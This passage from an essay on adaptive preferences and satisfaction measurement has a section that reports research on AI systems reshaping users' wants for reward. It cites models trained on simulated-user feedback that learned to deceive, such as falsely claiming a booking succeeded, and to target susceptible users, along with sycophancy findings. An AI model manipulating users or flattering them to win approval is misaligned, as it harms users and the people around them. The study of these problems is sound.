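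Viola Angelini and colleagues applied the method to life satisfaction in *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (2014). They studied people aged 50 and over in ten European countries and found that differences in how people used the scale explained much of the gap between countries. Adjusting for these differences also changed the countries' ranking.

The method assumes that people judge the imaginary person by the standard they apply to themselves. A woman who thinks hunger is terrible for others but normal for herself would violate this assumption, and her rating of an imaginary hungry woman would be of little use in interpreting her own score.

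Vignettes also can't separate a scale shift from a lower aspiration. If the worker has come to regard 4 as good enough, he will probably give a high rating to an imaginary man who earns 4. Adjusting for that rating would lower the worker's own score and might draw attention to his low pay, but it would also treat his sincere contentment as a mistake in how he uses the scale.

### Plant's case against the ideal measure

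Even if researchers could measure life satisfaction perfectly, we would still have to ask how much it matters. The philosopher Plant (2025) considers this question in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* Many researchers and policymakers prefer life satisfaction to other measures of subjective wellbeing, and the British Treasury uses it as its main measure of how policies affect wellbeing. Some supporters of the measure argue that it lets people judge their lives by whatever they consider important.

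Plant examines the theory that wellbeing consists in a person's overall evaluation of her life. The theory is attractive because it makes each person the authority on how well her life is going. Plant thinks it is a version of Derek Parfit's global desire theory, on which wellbeing depends on getting what you want for your life as a whole.

His main objection is that the theory makes wellbeing depend on whim. He imagines a man who decides one day that all that matters is having studied philosophy, which he has done, and the next day that all that matters is being King of England, which he is not. According to the theory, the man goes from the best possible life to the worst although only his opinion has changed. The theory also implies that anyone could have maximum wellbeing just by deciding that her life was perfect.

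Defenders could reply that the change of opinion has to be sincere. But Plant thinks this would let beliefs that people can't get rid of determine how well their lives are going. A gay man from a strict religious family may sincerely believe that he is living wrongly, and wish he didn't believe it. If his sincere belief determines how well his life is going, then it is going badly, and it is hard to see in what sense he is the authority on it.

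The philosopher Wayne Sumner adds two conditions. A person's satisfaction must be informed, meaning she would not lose it if she knew more, and it must be her own, not the result of manipulation. These conditions would rule out the satisfaction of some contented subjects, such as the worker if he would be furious to learn what other people earn for the same job. Plant replies that an informed and independent person can still change her mind about what matters as often as she likes.

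He also objects that the theory leaves out too many creatures. A dog can't evaluate its life as a whole, so on this theory setting it on fire would not make it worse off. The same goes for babies and some people with cognitive disabilities. The theory could be changed to count happiness for everyone, and life satisfaction as well for those who can judge their lives, but then life satisfaction would not be the only thing to measure, and individuals would no longer decide for themselves what makes their lives go well.

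Plant's objection about dogs and babies seems decisive against the theory as a complete account of wellbeing, but it matters little for a survey of adults. The whimsicality objection is more relevant to the worker's case. Few people change their standards overnight, but years of low pay might change his slowly, and on this theory he would then have lost nothing.

Plant thinks the survey scores probably capture something important, and recommends that governments keep using them while researchers look for better measures and work out whether other measures would favour different policies. He is sympathetic to hedonism, and so to measures of how people feel during the day. Such measures would avoid the problem of whimsicality, since nobody can become happy just by deciding to be.

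### A fall in satisfaction when things improve

Satisfaction can fall when people get more of the pay they are owed, if their aspirations rise faster than their pay. *The role of income aspirations in individual happiness* (Stutzer, 2004) provides evidence for this mechanism. It estimates people's aspirations from their evaluations of different incomes and compares these aspirations with their satisfaction with life. Other things being equal, people with higher income aspirations were less satisfied. Aspirations rose with a person's own income and the average income in the community.

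Suppose the worker has partly adapted. He earns 4 of the 8 he is owed and aspires to 5, so his satisfaction is 10 − (5 − 4) = 9. His employer then raises his wage to 6, and he learns in evening classes what his work is worth, which raises his aspiration to 8. His satisfaction falls to 10 − (8 − 6) = 8, even though his wage has gone up by 2 and the unpaid part has gone down from 4 to 2.

In this formula, the change in satisfaction equals the change in his wage minus the change in his aspiration, which is 2 − 3 = −1. An official who sees only the −1 can't tell whether the worker got a rise and learned to expect more, or just had his wage cut by 1. She could tell if the survey also recorded his wage and the wage he considers good enough.

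Satisfaction can fall even when redress is complete, because a worker's aspirations can rise above what he is owed. If his employer pays him the full 8 and he hopes for no more than that, his satisfaction will rise to 10. But if he gets his 8 and starts to hope for 10, his satisfaction will again be 8, a point lower than when his employer was withholding half his wage.

In *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, Berggren (2026) builds a dynamic model (one that follows people over time) in which this happens to people who are making their lives better. He takes from Arthur Schopenhauer the idea that we raise our expectations when our circumstances improve, so the pleasure fades, and from the economist Frank Knight the idea that a good life involves learning to want better and more demanding things. The people in the model can invest in broadening their outlook, which is valuable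 in itself but also raises the expectations by which they judge their lives. If personal development has positive value, their best course is to keep growing, and their expectations keep rising in the long run. They may then report less satisfaction even though their lives are better by a broader standard.

Schools and norms that reward merit could therefore benefit people but appear harmful in a satisfaction survey. Berggren recommends that governments also measure how people's expectations are changing and look at indicators of meaning and personal growth.

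The model explains how satisfaction and welfare can diverge, but it doesn't show how often they do. It also assumes that personal development is good in itself. Someone who thinks only satisfaction matters would see the same fall in satisfaction as a loss, as Elster's cardinal utilitarian did with the Industrial Revolution. And a government could misuse the idea by attributing any fall in satisfaction to its citizens' higher standards. To rule this out, we would need separate evidence that people's circumstances or abilities had improved.

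Alexis de Tocqueville described a similar effect in politics. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he observed that people patiently endure a grievance while it seems inevitable, but find it intolerable once they can imagine removing it. He argued that removing some abuses made people more sensitive to those that remained. He thought this helped explain why revolution came to France after decades of growing prosperity, under a king who was trying to reform the country. The region around Paris, where reform had gone furthest, was among the most revolutionary, while people near the mouth of the Loire, where much more of the old order survived, took up arms against the Revolution.

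Tocqueville worked from administrative records and had no way to measure satisfaction. The regions also differed in other ways, and a failed harvest and a bankrupt treasury gave people new reasons for anger. But his remark helps to explain why the worker's aspiration might jump from 5 to 8 after a pay rise of only 2. He has learned from the rise that his pay can change, and he has no reason to limit his hopes to 6.

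The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers documented what may be a modern case in *The Paradox of Declining Female Happiness* (2009). They relied mainly on an American survey that had asked people since 1972 whether they were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. In the 1970s women reported more happiness than men. Over the next 35 years women gained in pay, education and control over when to have children, yet their reported happiness fell, both in absolute terms and compared with men's, until the gap disappeared. The decline relative to men also appeared in many European countries and among women in very different situations, including mothers and women without children.

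Stevenson and Wolfers considered several explanations without settling on one. Women may have come to expect more, or to compare themselves with men instead of with other women, which would resemble the worker's higher aspiration. Women who took paid jobs may also have kept most of the housework, in which case part of their lives had got harder and the lower scores correctly reflected that. Or women in the 1970s may have felt obliged to say they were happy, and their daughters may have answered more honestly, in which case women's happiness might not have fallen at all.

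## What happens when satisfaction becomes the objective

An official whose budget depends on the underpaid worker's satisfaction score has a reason to change what the worker wants, whereas a statistician who only records the score does not. Lowering the worker's aspiration by one unit raises his satisfaction exactly as much as paying him one unit more, so if the score is all that matters to the official, she will do whichever is cheaper.

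Satisfaction scores can mislead once they become the objective, even if people rarely adapt on their own. In the German panel, people who fell into poverty stayed dissatisfied for years, which suggests that a satisfaction score can reveal poverty reasonably well while nobody is trying to change people's standards. But an official who gains from a higher score will look for the conditions in which people do adapt and try to create more of them. The economist Charles Goodhart argued more generally in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control.

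### Five workers and a budget of 20

Suppose five workers are all in the invented worker's position. Each earns 4, aspires to the 8 his employer owes him, and has a satisfaction of 6. An official has a budget of 20 and instructions to raise their mean satisfaction. Suppose also that raising one worker's wage by one unit costs her 5, perhaps because she has to pay inspectors and lawyers, and that lowering one worker's aspiration by one unit costs her 1, perhaps for a course on gratitude.

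| How she spends the 20 | Satisfaction of the five workers | Mean | Total wages still due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 20 |
| All on redress | 10, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.8 | 16 |
| All on reshaping | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 20 |

Redress raises a worker's wages by four units, which costs 4 × 5 = 20, so the budget covers only one worker. Reshaping lowers a worker's aspirations by four units, and doing this for all five workers costs 5 × 4 × 1 = 20, so the same budget covers everyone. Each point of satisfaction costs 5 through redress and 1 through reshaping. An official who cares about equality or about the least satisfied worker would also choose reshaping, since it brings all five to a satisfaction of 10.

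If she gets another 20 next year, she won't use it to pay the wages, because the scale stops at 10 and more pay would no longer improve anyone's score. If she had pursued redress throughout, she would have paid all five workers in full after five years.

Her incentives would be worse if the wages came out of her own budget. Suppose each unit of pay costs her 5. She could then cut a worker's wage by one unit, spend 1 on lowering his aspiration to match, and save 4 with no change in his score. Once costs matter, she has a clear reason to choose the cheapest option, although Elster warned that preferences which adapt without limit leave a policymaker with no guidance.

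The official might, with good intentions, try a wage-enforcement scheme in one town and a resilience course in another, then expand the one that yields more satisfaction points per pound. She may believe that the course helps people, and she may be right, since Breakey gives good reasons for thinking that people are better off without hopeless wants. But she has treated the course as a substitute for enforcing wages, and has chosen it over enforcement because it scored better.

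The result depends on the prices. People who remember better pay seem to mind its loss for a long time, so lowering their aspirations could be expensive. If doing so cost 6 per unit, the official would pay the wages instead. Whether the workers received what their employers owed them would therefore depend on how hard it was to persuade them to want less.

### What the British Treasury pays for a point

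British civil servants already put a monetary value on changes in life satisfaction when they compare policies. HM Treasury explains how in *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), a supplement to the Green Book, the government's manual on weighing costs and benefits. The government updated the Green Book in February 2026, but when an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, that June whether she planned to update the wellbeing supplement, she still cited the 2021 edition, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

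The unit of value is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is a change of one point on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year, so a one-point change that lasts six months counts as half a WELLBY. HM Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. Its *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* derives the lower figure from the value the government places on a year of life in good health, and the upper figure from the estimated effect of income on life satisfaction.

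For the five workers, redress produces 4 points, worth £52,000 a year, and reshaping produces 20 points, worth £260,000. The calculation values a point the same whichever route produces it. Even if the lower aspirations lasted only about ten weeks, reshaping would be worth about as much as a year of redress for one worker.

Analysts do have to consider adaptation, but mainly by asking how long an effect lasts. HM Treasury notes that people get used to many changes, though usually not to unemployment or noise. The question makes sense for a new park, but it can make redress for the workers look worse. Suppose the worker who receives his 8 starts to aspire to 10 after six months. His gain then falls from 4 points to 2, and the first year of redress is worth £39,000 instead of £52,000. But if the reshaped workers' aspirations stay low, analysts count their gain in full.

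HM Treasury also advises officials to support people's "internal" resources as well as changing external conditions. It gives the example of a new cycle path, which does little for people who lack the skills or motivation to cycle. It also mentions cognitive behavioural therapy, which has lasting benefits for people with mild to moderate depression. Programmes like these can do a great deal of good, and are a problem only when an official offers one in place of something a person is owed.

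Other parts of an appraisal can help distinguish the routes. Officials can examine how a policy affects different groups, and the national wellbeing statistics cover personal finances as well as feelings. An analyst who looked at pay would see that reshaping had left it at 4, but she would still need a contract or a law to find out what employers owe the workers.

Some researchers want to give satisfaction more weight. LSE's *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision making* describes a project on the value for money of major British policies. The project defines value as citizens' wellbeing and measures it by their self-reported life satisfaction. Under that definition, the reshaped workers' 20 points would count as more value than the paid worker's 4.

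### Law, rights and elections

Defenders of such metrics can reply that officials in a democracy are not free to act like the official in the example. Employment law entitles a worker to his wages however he feels, courts protect his rights, and voters can remove a government that tries to condition them. Officials also work to objectives set by ministers rather than simply maximising a number. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) promises to make clear that a project is not automatically poor value for money because its measured benefits fall short of its costs.

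This is a good answer to the extreme case. If one of the five workers sues, the court will not consider his satisfaction score when deciding whether his employer must pay. The reply also suggests that satisfaction is a reasonable objective once people have what others owe them. A government may well spend what is left on making them happier, and some of that spending may change what they want.

But the reply relies on rights rather than the score to protect the worker. Rights can protect him even when he is satisfied, and anyone who appeals to them has accepted that satisfaction is not all that counts.

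The law also leaves officials a lot of discretion. A department can legally pay for a resilience course instead of two more wage inspectors, although fewer workers will then get the wages they are owed. Courts mostly act when somebody complains, and a contented worker is less likely to complain. An inspectorate that checks payrolls without waiting for complaints would protect that worker better. Sometimes the law is part of the injustice, as it was for the wives Mill wrote about in 1869, who could not vote to change it.

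Elections can reward the official as well as restrain her. The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report* (2026) uses data from 1996 to 2025 and finds that governments receive a larger share of the vote when wellbeing is higher. The organisation campaigns for wellbeing policy, so it has an interest in this conclusion. If the conclusion is right, a government has an electoral reason to raise satisfaction, and it could benefit from either route. The best protection elections offer may be opposition candidates, who gain by telling voters that they should expect more.

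### Systems that can change their users

An AI system can be in much the same position as the official. Engineers often train systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to get a higher numerical reward. If the reward is a user's clicks or approval, the system can increase it by serving the user better or by making the user easier to please.

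*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gave this problem a mathematical form. It discusses Elster's adaptive preferences as one kind of preference change, and starts from a standard model called a Markov decision process. The model contains a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step and never changes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

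In their extension, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, it can change. The model has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S, A and T are the states, actions and transition function, as before. Θ is a set of possible "cognitive states" of the person, and each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function now covers the person as well as the world:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

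This is the probability that the world will next be in state sₜ₊₁ and the person in cognitive state θₜ₊₁, given their current states and the system's action. For the underpaid worker, *s* would be his wage and θ would include his aspiration, and an action could change either.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. The model therefore covers much more than adaptive preferences. It applies equally to someone who changes her mind because she has learned something.

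The same person can now evaluate the same event in two ways, so it may be unclear which policy is best. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. In his natural state, Bob assigns a reward of −100 to seeing them and +10 to being left alone. Once influenced, he assigns +100 to seeing them. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

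Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, meaning that Bob evaluates each step as he feels at that step. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, and every later one earns 100. Over a horizon of *H* steps, constant influence yields −100 + 100(*H* − 1), while leaving him alone yields 10*H*:

| Horizon | Always influence Bob | Always leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
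| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, the policy that maximizes satisfaction is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he strongly objects at the start. His later enthusiasm counts at every remaining step and outweighs his objection, which counts only once.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for cases with two reward functions, where the system can move the person from the first to the second but not back. If the average reward the system can obtain after the change is higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person. This is because a gain at every step accumulates until it exceeds any temporary loss. For example, if making a worker accept low pay causes distress that lowers satisfaction by a total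 of 12 points, and then yields one extra point a month, the gains exceed the loss after a year.

A short horizon rules out influence whose benefits come later, but it can encourage other kinds. In another example, users enjoy clickbait at first, but it makes them distrust later recommendations. A system that considers only the next click will always choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

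### Freezing the person's first preferences

An obvious response is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. A system would then gain nothing by making Bob like conspiracy theories, because they would still score −100 under his original preferences.

Judging the system only by Bob's initial preferences works if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system's best policy is to keep him one, and to influence him back if he stops being one by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again from time to time may not help, since someone the system has kept in one state may repeat the preferences he has there.

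Lock-in protects people's preferences from later influence, but it also preserves the effects of earlier influence, which makes it a particular danger for people who have adapted to deprivation. Suppose a system learned the preferences of the women in Andhra Pradesh before the government programme began, when they did not consider their conditions unhealthy. If it then kept to those preferences, it would have no reason to tell the women about clean water and might have a reason not to.

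Serving a person's original preferences does not guarantee that the person stays the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to write, and he would become a poet who wished he weren't one. Every step would satisfy his original preferences, even though he was miserable.

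### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including the two already described:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | The earlier self's objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Lock-in, or a later self who is miserable |
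| Natural shifts reward | The person's as he would have developed without the system | He cannot improve on that development, and harmful influence is still possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter his development | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Clickbait, and poor performance on longer tasks |
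| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version's, each with a veto | Often only inaction is allowed |

The final reward objective is the most permissive of influence. In Bob's case, it favours influencing him even over a single step, because it evaluates the outcome using the preferences he has after becoming a conspiracy theorist.

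Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires every version of the person to consider the policy at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. This protects Bob, because his natural self vetoes the conspiracy theories, but one version's veto can also block useful help.

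The underpaid worker's demanding self would veto a course that lowered his aspiration to 4. If his contented self would still choose 8 over 4, as Baber would expect, then neither self objects to payment and the system may arrange it. But if low pay had changed him so much that he would turn the money down, his contented self could veto the payment.

Choosing a privileged version of the person would solve the problem if we knew which version to choose, but we can't work that out from the numbers. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge −100 while tired and +100 once energised. Mathematically her case is identical to Bob's, but many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No rule that uses only the numbers can do both. To tell the cases apart, we need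 to know something about exercise and conspiracy theories, just as we need to know about the worker's contract to see what is wrong with his score of 10.

The examples are deliberately simple and show that each objective can fail, not how often it would in practice. But Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function and exactly how its actions change them, so the difficulty doesn't come merely from poor information. Real systems would have to estimate both. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to weigh a friend's past and future selves.

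### Models trained to please

Later experiments tested whether language models learn to exploit approval. Companies usually train chatbots partly on human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because an answer can score well by flattering or misleading the reader.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2025). The models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive behaviour, such as claiming to have made a booking that had failed, or encouraging a user with an addiction to take drugs. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating the others properly. An average approval score or a test on typical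 users could easily miss this. Further safety training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The users in that experiment were software, but a milder version of the problem occurred with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it.

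In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

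Optimizing a chatbot for user satisfaction may harm someone other than the user. If a man has treated his sister badly and a chatbot assures him that he did nothing wrong, he will be more satisfied and rate the chatbot higher because it has made her claim easier to ignore. She will be less likely to get an apology.

A study of ordinary use supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Serious potential for distortion was rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs and about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. Ratings tended to fall below the usual level when users appeared to have acted on a distorted value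 judgement, but users who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations favourably.

That last pattern resembles the case of the contented subject, since people are unlikely to complain about a mistake they haven't noticed. But the study is observational, and people who already hold unusual beliefs may both seek out agreement and rate it highly.

These studies provide good evidence that approval can reward flattery and deception, but much less evidence that AI systems permanently change what people want. Cheng and colleagues measured attitudes soon after a conversation, and Williams and colleagues had no real users whose wants could change. To find out whether a chatbot lowers its users' aspirations, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years and compare them with people who didn't use it.

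### Kanwal and Tran's five limits

One option is to let systems influence people, but only within limits. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that any system people use for long enough will affect what they want, so aiming for no influence is unrealistic. They criticise ParetoUD for this reason. Doing nothing always passes its test, and they expect the test would often recommend nothing else.

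They propose that a system should try to improve its estimate of a person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** It should not create too much conflict between the person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** The person should not look back on the whole process with much regret.
- **Bounded influence:** It should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
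- **Epistemic integrity:** It should not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should protect the person's future options.

Kanwal and Tran write most of these as inequalities. Bounded influence, for example, limits the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline, with one limit for each step and another for the sum over all steps. They suggest several ways to measure this distance, depending on how a system represents preferences, but they don't choose one or say where to set the limits, and they report no experiments. The proposal outlines conditions a system would have to meet, but nobody can yet use it to tell whether a real system would be safe.

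We can still ask how the constraints would apply if a system lowered the underpaid worker's aspiration from 8 to 4. He might well pass the test of inner coherence, since his wants would no longer conflict with his circumstances. He would also look back without regret. If the system had told him nothing false, it would satisfy epistemic integrity. Empowerment might favour paying him, because money would give him more options, but that constraint matters mainly when the system is unsure what he wants, and he now seems quite sure.

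Bounded influence is the constraint most likely to protect him, because a fall from 8 to 4 is a large change. But suppose he had already adapted to 4 before he used the system. Telling him what his employer owes him might raise his aspiration from 4 to 8, an equally large change in the other direction. A limit on distance alone would not distinguish between the two changes. Kanwal and Tran recognise this problem, and say that comparing a person's development with how they would have developed without intervention is not enough where existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination or violence. Intervention may then be necessary, they say, to preserve the person's agency.

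### Influence without an earlier wrong

The official and the AI system face a similar incentive, but the injustice may be different. The worker's employer had wronged him before anyone tried to change his aspiration, so he was already owed redress. Bob had no such claim before the system showed him conspiracy theories. If he has been wronged, it is by being manipulated, and the remedy would be to stop manipulating him and perhaps to help him recover.

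A system can therefore influence a user without wronging anybody. Diana may be glad of her trainer, and a student may come to love mathematics because a good tutoring program made it interesting. The main question in these cases is whether the influence was legitimate. That question is not enough in the worker's case, because he would still be owed his wages even if the influence were honest and he welcomed it.

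None of the eight objectives accounts for this debt. All eight score a policy by how some version of the person evaluates it, so even if the model included the debt in the state of the world, along with the wage, it would affect the result only if at least one of those versions cared about it.

The two problems can also occur together. Suppose a shop trains its complaints chatbot to earn high customer ratings and to pay out as little as possible, and a customer who was overcharged by £50 complains to it. A refund might earn five stars and cost the shop £50. If a warm apology and an explanation that everyone's prices have gone up also earn five stars, at almost no cost, training will favour the apology. The ratings would be the same either way, so anyone checking the chatbot would have to compare the refunds with the overcharges.

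## Objectives that try to discount reshaped wants

An official will stop paying for gratitude courses if lower aspirations no longer raise the score she has to maximise. Philosophers and economists have proposed several objectives that might have this effect, though some of them were trying to solve other problems. Most of these objectives are still meant to give people what they want or value, but they change which wants count, or compare people without measuring how satisfied they are.

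### Counting only informed preferences

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi thought that some wants should not count. In a 1977 essay he distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in what she says and does, from her true preferences. These are the preferences she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He also left out antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism or envy. In 1986 the political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". He contrasted filters on what goes into a social decision with filters on what comes out, such as a bill of rights that forbids some policies whatever people prefer.

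Researchers can't use a survey to find out what people would want if they knew everything, but they could give people information before asking them, or look at how similar but better-informed people answer. Suppose the underpaid worker learns that others earn 8 for the same work, and his aspiration returns to 8. His informed satisfaction is then 6, down from the 10 he used to report. The American students paid themselves more once they saw what others had taken, which suggests that information can raise aspirations in this way.

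Information helps less when someone already knows the facts and thinks she deserves no better. Superson (2005) argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* that the usual tests, which require such things as full information and the absence of psychosis, do not exclude deformed desires such as women's slavish desires. Hill's deferential wife could read every study of how couples divide housework and still consider her own interests less important than her husband's.

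Superson therefore adds a requirement inspired by Kant. She argues that it is irrational for a person who appreciates her own equal worth to adopt a deformed desire. This seems to identify what is wrong with the wife's deference. But the requirement concerns how a person regards herself rather than how others have treated her. The worker who read the Stoics knows what his employer owes him and thinks himself as good as anyone. His contentment passes both Harsanyi's test and this one, so he still scores 10 with only half his wage.

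### Subtracting the effects of injustice

If some preferences are suspect because of injustice, as Enoch holds, we could try to correct for it directly. Suppose the worker's aspiration has fallen from 8 to 4, and we estimate that 3 units of the fall came from years of unjust pay and 1 from growing older. Adding back the 3 gives an aspiration of 7 and a corrected satisfaction of 10 − (7 − 4) = 7.

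Like Enoch's own account, this calculation assumes we already know the pay was unjust, so the corrected score can't help us discover the injustice. Two statisticians who disagreed about fair pay would publish different satisfaction figures for the same workers. The method is more useful once someone has established the injustice by other means. A court might then want to know how far the injustice had shaped the worker's wants, for example when he has told his employer to keep the money.

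It also matters what we replace a discounted preference with. If the official drops the worker's satisfaction from her total, she no longer has any reason to do things for him, so a rule meant to protect victims makes them count for less. Adding back the lost aspiration avoids this, but requires guessing what he would have wanted without the injustice. We can base that guess on the worker's earlier aspiration, but the woman who underfeeds herself may never have had a different one.

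### Equivalent income

Economists have developed a measure that uses people's preferences but ignores how satisfied they are. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert start from the Same-Preference Principle. If two people rank possible lives the same way, the one whose life they both rank higher is better off, even if he is less satisfied. The same goes for one person at different times.

Satisfaction scores can violate this principle. Decancq and colleagues mention people who have lost a limb and who, like the colostomy patients, are satisfied again but would still prefer not to have the condition. They also imagine two people in the same job. One comes from a poor family, has little education and is glad to have found work. The other has rich parents and a degree, and is disappointed. A government that wanted to equalise satisfaction would take money from the glad worker and give it to the disappointed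 one.

To calculate an equivalent income, we describe a person's life by her income, *y*, and its other features, *x*, such as her health. We then choose a reference level for those other features, *x̃*, such as good health. Her equivalent income, *y*\*, is the income at which she would be indifferent between her actual life and a life at the reference level:

(*y*, *x*) is exactly as good for her as (*y*\*, *x̃*)

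It follows that *y*\* equals her actual income minus the most she would pay to move from *x* to *x̃*.

Suppose the underpaid worker has a bad back. In this invented example, satisfaction still depends only on pay and aspiration:

| | Pay | Aspiration | Satisfaction | Pay he would give up for a healthy back | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| His aspiration falls | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
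| He also comes to care less about his health | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Employer pays in full, and his wants are as at first | 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

When his aspiration falls, his satisfaction rises from 6 to 10 but his equivalent income stays at 3, because he would still give up the same amount of pay for a healthy back. An official who maximised equivalent income would therefore gain nothing by teaching him to expect less money. But she could gain by teaching him to care less about his health, which raises his equivalent income to 3.8 in the third row with no change in his pay or his back.

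The measure therefore corrects for lowered aspirations but not for changed rankings. It handles the case of the colostomy patients well because it counts what they would give up to live without a colostomy, however content they are. It records no loss for a deaf person who would give up nothing to hear, which respects her own view of her life. But it also records no loss of freedom for an enslaved man who would give up nothing to be free, and this is the case where we most need it to record one.

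Some philosophers and economists object that people's preferences often come from their upbringing, for which they are not responsible. Decancq and colleagues answer that people's choices also have causes they do not control, so excusing people on this ground might leave no room for responsibility. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants compensation for his expensive tastes, but it is less convincing for the woman who underfeeds herself, since she isn't asking for anything and, under the measure, is responsible for a preference that leaves her hungry.

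Researchers can ask people directly what they would give up. *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (Da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in the Marseille area that asked 542 people how much less they would have been willing to consume over the past year in return for perfect health. They chose from cards that ran from nothing to more than 1,500 euros a month, and a fifth either refused or did not know how to answer. People often construct their preferences while answering, especially about things they have little experience of, which is a particular problem for people who have been deprived all their lives.

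Alternatively, researchers can infer the trade-offs from satisfaction surveys. If better health raises satisfaction as much as a certain amount of income does, that amount is a rough estimate of what better health is worth to people. A 2024 study of Delhi slums used this method and found relatively low values for education and health. Residents may have come to care less about schools and doctors they could not get, but the estimates may also be biased, for instance because the survey left out something that affects both health and satisfaction.

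Decancq and colleagues applied the method to Russian panel data from 1995 to 2003 in *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences*. They found that satisfaction, spending and equivalent income picked out different groups as worst off. Da Costa and colleagues report that the features they included covered wage arrears, which are wages not paid on time. Equivalent income seems close to a measure of redress here, because it falls when employers withhold wages. But the fall equals the value that workers place on being free of arrears, not the sum their employers owe, so workers who had grown resigned to late pay could appear to lose little.

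Like a survey of capabilities, equivalent income also doesn't distinguish a charity's gift from wages that the employer pays.

### Improvements that cannot run in a circle

The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has worked on a more general problem since 1971. Economists judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but if the economy changes those preferences, their standard changes along with what they are measuring. He thinks they can still measure progress if preferences change in a particular way.

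Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, defines preferences as adaptive if people who prefer a new situation before they get it also prefer it afterwards. For example, someone with adaptive preferences who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after she has moved and got used to it. This definition is broader than Elster's because it also includes preferences that never change.

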